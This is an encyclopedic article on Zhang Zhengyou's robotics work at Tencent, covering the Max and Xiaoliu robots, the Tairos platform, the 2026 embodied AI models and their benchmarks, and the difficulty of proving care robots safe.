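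The main weakness of these tests is that Max could not see. Motion-capture equipment in the room tracked its position, and the team supplied a map of the terrain in advance. The team later mounted a depth camera on the robot's head and trained another network to choose the same codes from the camera's images. A video shows the robot moving with similar agility, but all the results described above relied on the motion-capture equipment.

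In the last stage, two Max robots played tag in a square of 4.5 by 4.5 metres with hurdles and a pole. The chaser won by getting within 0.6 metres of the evader. If the evader came within 0.3 metres of a flag first, the two swapped roles and the flag reappeared elsewhere. The network received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and trained for about 40 hours against its earlier versions. This self-play used TLeague, software from 2020 that Han and Zhang had co-authored. Both had also worked on a program that played the video game *StarCraft II*.

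On the real robots, the chaser sometimes stopped pursuing an evader that was about to reach the flag, and pounced when it was close to a catch. Han and colleagues called this behaviour lifelike strategy. A simpler explanation for stopping is that a chaser close to the evader when the roles swap is about to be caught. One of the researchers also played two games against the trained network, steering a second Max with a joystick and a conventional controller, and lost both. The researcher's robot could travel at 0.8 metres per second and its opponent at only 0.5, but the researcher's robot could not turn sharply or pounce. Two games with such different controllers are not enough to tell whether the network won through better strategy or greater agility.

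Other groups were teaching quadrupeds to clear obstacles at the same time. Han and colleagues argued that those methods needed carefully designed rewards and a graded series of exercises, whereas theirs got natural movement from the dog data. They acknowledged that such data are expensive to collect. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2024. Its contributions note lists Han as the project's organiser and main writer. It credits Zhang with "general scope advice" and consistent support for the team, so Max is better evidence of his work as a director than as an inventor.

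### A robot for the home

In September 2024 the laboratory combined several of these lines of work in The Five, a general-purpose home robot with four legs, wheels, tactile skin and hands. According to TechNode's *Tencent Robotics X Lab reveals The Five, a hybrid home help robot* (2024), the company reported that it could walk, carry objects and interact with people in laboratory tests. Wheels let it move faster on flat floors, while legs let it cross obstacles. A version of Max already had both, but The Five had straight legs. The laboratory also worked on two-armed robots. Tencent Tech's *How Dual-Arm Humanoid Robots Collaborate Seamlessly* describes the difficulties, which include grasping unfamiliar objects and keeping the arms from colliding.

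A bibliography of Zhang's papers shows that members of the Ollie and Max teams still publish with him. Seven of the nine people who wrote a 2026 paper, including Zhang and Han, had worked on Max. As of July 2025, Robotics X had not put a robot of its own on the market. Tencent now supplies software to other robot makers through the platform described in its *TAIROS Open Platform for Embodied Intelligence*. The software includes vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements.

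## Robot software, elderly care and his public views on safety, 2024 to 2026

Robotics X turned from building robots to supplying their software partly out of need. Zhang told Zheng in July 2025 that the laboratory had to work with hardware makers to refine its technology, which would otherwise "remain stuck in the laboratory". According to 凤凰网科技, he has also said that Tencent would rather provide a platform and a "brain" than duplicate other firms' hardware. The strategy also makes commercial sense because Tencent does not have to guess which kind of robot will sell.

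The Futian Laboratory opened on 15 November 2024 with Zhang as director. It focuses on embodied AI for the places where people live and works with Robotics X on the platform and the models. In October 2026 凤凰网科技 reported that Liao Hongtao, a former joint chief technology officer of UBTech, had joined to lead the laboratory's work on embodied AI. Liao had been in charge of UBTech's robot operating system, which is useful experience because Tencent wants its software to run on many different robots.

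Robotics X and the Futian Laboratory released the platform, Tairos, in July 2025. It offers models and development tools, and in July 2026 Tencent added software agents that coordinate the models. Robot makers connect to it through a software development kit, which they build into their own programs, and an interface that lets those programs send requests to Tencent's models. Tencent's cloud business sells related services, including computing power for training, data storage and remote control of robots, according to 紫牛新闻's *聚焦WAIC｜腾讯升级发布具身智能全栈方案，ADP 4.0海外版正式上线* (2026).

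Within days of the release, Zheng named Dobot (Yuejiang Technology), Leju, Zhongqing and Unitree as companies whose robots used Tairos. A year later, 羊城晚报's *2026WAIC丨让具身智能听懂人，腾讯一次发布三大具身基座模型* (2026) gave a longer list of Robotics X's partners, including the robot maker AgiBot and the engineering company Bosch. The newspaper said they were exploring uses with the laboratory, so the list is not evidence of sales.

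The most concrete case is a cosmetics factory in Shanghai, where Dobot's robots used a Tencent model to assemble droppers and bottles. They succeeded in more than 95 per cent of tasks, according to 上观新闻's *腾讯×越疆* (2026), a promotional article that does not give the number of attempts. 韦 (2026) reported in *WAIC观察｜从展台到产线，具身智能还差几步* that Liu Min, who runs Bosch's robot business in China, said factories would not pay for a robot unless it finished each cycle within 6 seconds and was more than 99 per cent accurate.

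### The models of July 2026

On 18 July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Tencent presented three models for robots. Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 interprets scenes, Hy-Embodied-RxBrain-1.0 plans and predicts, and Hy-Embodied-VLA-0.5 produces movements. Tencent had already released Hy-Embodied-VLA-0.5 on 15 June, according to Tencent's model page *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), although newspapers called all three models new.

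Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can point to the handle of a mug, estimate a distance or suggest a robot's next step, but other software has to move the robot. Zhang was one of the project's two supervisors, according to the technical paper, *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026).

The model has about 30 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, a small piece of text or image. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides much of the network into specialised parts and sends each token to only a few. The computer must still store all 30 billion parameters, but it does roughly as much computation as a much smaller model, so the robot gets its answer sooner. A separate image encoder accepts pictures of any size and shape, which preserves detail that resizing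 would lose.

Tencent's team started with a general vision-language model and trained it further on tasks such as locating objects, judging depth and choosing where to grip. After a round of worked examples came reinforcement learning. The model produced 16 answers to each question, a program scored them from 0 to 1, and training made the better-than-average answers more likely. The scoring rule depended on the kind of answer. For an estimated distance p with a true value of p*, it was:

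score = max(0, 1 − 2|p − p*| / p*)

If a cup is 2 metres away, an estimate of 2.2 metres scores 0.8, and one that is off by a metre or more scores zero. Under right-or-wrong marking, estimates of 2.2 metres and 5 metres would both have scored zero.

The team used the resulting model only to generate training data. It produced four chains of reasoning for each of a large number of questions, and the team discarded those with wrong answers or poor reasoning. They used the remaining million or so to train a copy of the model from before its training on the worked examples. Precise measurements call for short, decisive answers, while choosing between options benefits from longer reasoning, so the team trained one version for each and merged their parameters into the final model.

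They compared it with three models of similar size on 38 benchmarks. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Kind of task | Benchmarks | Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Qwen3.6-A3B | Embodied-R1.5 | Cosmos3-Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the scene | 23 | 68.6 | 63.7 | 59.2 | 55.8 |
| Choosing an action and predicting its effect | 8 | 64.1 | 58.7 | 58.8 | 53.5 |
| Planning over time and recovering from failure | 7 | 57.4 | 55.9 | 52.9 | 48.9 |

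Tencent's model averaged 65.6 across 38 benchmarks, against 61.2 for Qwen3.6-A3B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba. Almost half of that lead comes from two benchmarks, one on pointing and one on finding the usable parts of objects, where it led by about 37 and 38 points. On the other 36, its lead averaged about 2.5 points. Tencent ran the comparison itself, and one of the benchmarks is its own.

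Tencent's progress since its previous generation is clearer. The small version of that model, released in April, averaged 57.2 on the same benchmarks. The new model came within a point of the large version, which uses about ten times as many parameters for each token. That large version had averaged 67.0 on an earlier set of 22 benchmarks, compared with 63.6 for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, according to *HY-Embodied-0.5* (2026).

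The team also tested the new model on two navigation tasks in simulated houses, and it scored highest on both. Following written directions, it stopped within 3 metres of the goal in 57.9 per cent of attempts, compared with 57.5 per cent for the next-best model. Given only the name of an object to find, such as a sofa, it succeeded in 38.3 per cent, compared with 36.1 per cent for Qwen. Other researchers have since included the model in *AIRIS* (November 2026), a benchmark of social understanding in first-person video.

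RxBrain is smaller, with about 6.2 billion parameters in total. It divides a task into steps and produces a written instruction and a picture of the expected result for each one, according to Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-RxBrain-1.0* (2026). For example, one step in folding a sock could have an instruction to fold it in half and a picture of the folded sock. Zhang told 韦 and other journalists that this worked markedly better than planning in text alone.

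The team trained the third model, Hy-Embodied-VLA-0.5, on more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations recorded with a fingertip device and motion-capture cameras. According to the model page *Hy Embodied 0.5 VLA UMI*, it scored 90.9 per cent on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, and 90.1 per cent when the test varied the scenes. It also transferred to four kinds of real robot. The small drop between the two scores is encouraging, but simulated objects are a poor guide to how a real hand or patient will respond to pressure.

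### A field without a settled method

Zhang has been cautious about the current state of robots but optimistic about their distant future. In July 2025 he told Zheng that embodied AI had not even reached the stage of the first "brick" mobile phone, let alone the iPhone. Many people used those early phones despite their high price, whereas most humanoid robots were still in research or collecting data. He nevertheless had "no doubt" that humanoid robots would enter every household in his lifetime.

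In his conference speech on 18 July 2026, Zhang called the smartest AI of the day a "brain in a vat", after the philosophical thought experiment about a brain kept alive in a tank and fed artificial signals. He said AI reasons and writes well but does not interact directly with the physical world. It may not really understand where objects are or what can be done with them, and it struggles to adjust while it acts. He described language as only one channel for expressing intelligence.

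His team's results support part of this argument. Qwen, a general-purpose model, scored higher overall than Embodied-R1.5 and Cosmos3-Nano, two models built for robots. Qwen has more parameters than either, but its scores suggest that a model can learn a good deal about space without a body. The results better support the claim that acting and adjusting are difficult, since all four models scored lowest on planning over time and recovering from failure.

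In an interview published the next day, *对话腾讯张正友* (郑, 2026), Zhang said that developers of large language models had settled on a common set of methods but developers of embodied AI had not. In 2025 the industry favoured vision-language-action models. In 2026 it was discussing world models, which predict what will happen after an action, but had not agreed on how to build them. Zhang considered prediction the main thing that vision-language-action models lacked.

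He did expect robots to keep separate layers for understanding, planning and movement, he told 韦, because this resembles the structure of the human brain. The analogy is not a strong argument, since engineers often succeed with designs unlike anything in nature. A better reason is that a robot has to plan its task over seconds or minutes but correct its grip within milliseconds.

Other companies named different main obstacles. Wang Xiaogang, the chairman of Ace Robotics, said the hardest problem was connecting hardware, data, models and real uses in a loop, so that each improved the others. *China's robot firms' lament* (Chen, 2026) reported that AgiBot's Yao Maoqing stressed the shortage of data about the physical world. Zhang Jianzhong, the head of the chip designer Moore Threads, which sells the processors that larger models would need, also pointed to the small size of current models,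 according to Yicai's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026).

Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, said in August 2026 that a robot trained thoroughly in one setting can succeed almost every time, but that its success rate falls sharply when the objects or surroundings change. It usually gets the broad movement right and fails in the last few centimetres or millimetres, where it cannot correct small errors through touch. He expected a breakthrough in two or three years at best, and perhaps not for ten, according to 网易智能's *王兴兴谈具身智能"ChatGPT时刻"* (2026).

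These accounts are more compatible than they look, because Zhang also wants more data and both he and Wang Xingxing regard touch as a central problem. Zhang said that developers needed to combine web videos, first-person recordings, measurements from sensor gloves and the records of remotely controlled robots. Zhang and Wang differ more in how much failure they would accept. Wang's threshold for a breakthrough was a robot that completed about 80 per cent of tasks in 80 per cent of unfamiliar places. Such a robot could be useful for tidying a meeting room, but it would be far too unreliable to help someone out of bed.

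### Safe contact with people

Zhang accepted imperfect robots in factories, where the surroundings are orderly and the range of objects is small, but he told 韦 that a robot in the home must be 100 per cent safe. He told 郑 that it would be unacceptable for a care robot to crush an old person's bones while helping them up. Most industrial objects can tolerate a grip that is a little too firm or too loose, but a frail person cannot. He considered elderly care one of the hardest uses Tencent was exploring and wanted more companies to work on it.

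Part of the difficulty is speed. Zhang said that feedback from touch takes about 1 millisecond and feedback from vision perhaps 30. If a robot's hand closes on someone's arm at 100 millimetres per second, and each millimetre of squeeze adds 10 newtons of resistance, roughly the weight of a litre of water, then the hand moves 3 millimetres in 30 milliseconds and the force grows by 30 newtons, compared with 0.1 millimetres and 1 newton in 1 millisecond. These values are illustrative, but they show how much harder a robot could squeeze before its cameras detected a problem. Cameras also cannot measure force directly, and the robot's own hand often blocks their view.

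Zhang therefore wants to combine touch, force and vision with large models. This is difficult because about 30 touch readings arrive for every vision reading, and a large model may need much longer than a millisecond to process one. A safe robot needs a fast controller that can loosen the robot's grip without waiting for the large model. The large model can decide whom to help and how, while the controller limits the force.

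Tencent's test case is Xiaoliu ("Little Six"), the successor to its 2024 home robot, The Five. Tencent first showed Xiaoliu in public in July 2026. Cables drive its joints, much as tendons move fingers. It gives massages, which requires pressing on a person with the right force. The laboratory recorded the massage technique with equipment that combined force, touch and vision, then used reinforcement learning to reproduce the movements and pressure. 羊城晚报 reported that Xiaoliu could be with people safely but gave no force measurements or results from tests with elderly people. Tencent plans to take the robot into places such as care homes to improve it.

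Testing alone cannot show that such a robot is completely safe. If a robot lifts people n times without injuring anyone, and the risk is the same each time, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk per lift is below about 3/n. Showing that it injures fewer than one person in a million lifts would take about 3 million lifts without an injury. A care home with 500 lifts a day would need more than 16 years. A thousand such homes could finish in a week, but all their residents would be exposed to the risk before the test was complete. The result would apply only to similar people and rooms, and to the software version tested.

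Even a very good factory result falls far short of this standard. At the forum that 韦 covered, Yao said AgiBot's robots had handled more than 60,000 products in six days on a line in Nanchang with 99.99 per cent success, after running there for three or four months. That is about six failures. A robot with the same failure rate in the imaginary care home would make a mistake every 20 days. Most mistakes would not injure anyone, but Zhang said that physical contact with people allowed no errors.

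Good design can reduce how much manufacturers have to prove through testing. Weaker motors, soft surfaces and a hard limit on force would make serious injury unlikely even when the software is wrong. Zhang acknowledged this when he told 韦 that safety depends on the robot's physical form as well as its intelligence. But a robot strong enough to lift an adult could also hurt them, and it could drop them if it stopped or let go, which is how many machines are made safe. His figure of 100 per cent is therefore more convincing as a design goal than as something a manufacturer could demonstrate. Xiaoliu's massages are a more sensible starting point than lifting, because the robot can stop and withdraw without letting anyone fall.

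The press reports of Zhang's remarks in July 2025 and July 2026 include no comments from him on regulation, robot ethics or wider risks from AI.

### His posts in 2026

Reports from July and October 2026 describe Zhang as chief scientist of Tencent, director of Robotics X and director of the Futian Laboratory. He no longer runs Tencent AI Lab, which the company abolished in March 2026. Its staff moved to the department for large language models and to a centre for cooperation with universities and industry, according to *谷歌诺奖团队解散，大厂AI研究体系为何集体进入大洗牌？* (覃, 2026). It is unclear whether Zhang had given up the post before the lab closed. The undated speaker page of IVMSP 2026, a signal-processing workshop scheduled for June, still called him director of Tencent AI Lab and Robotics X, probably because nobody had updated his biography.

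Zhang's title is easy to confuse with that of Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. 黄 (2026) reported in *腾讯再调内部AI架构* that Tencent merged its departments for language models and multimodal models under Yao on 23 July 2026. Yao is responsible for the company's general models for text, images, video, speech and 3D objects, and Zhang for robotics. Their work overlaps, since Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 uses a language model from the Hy series, which Yao oversees.
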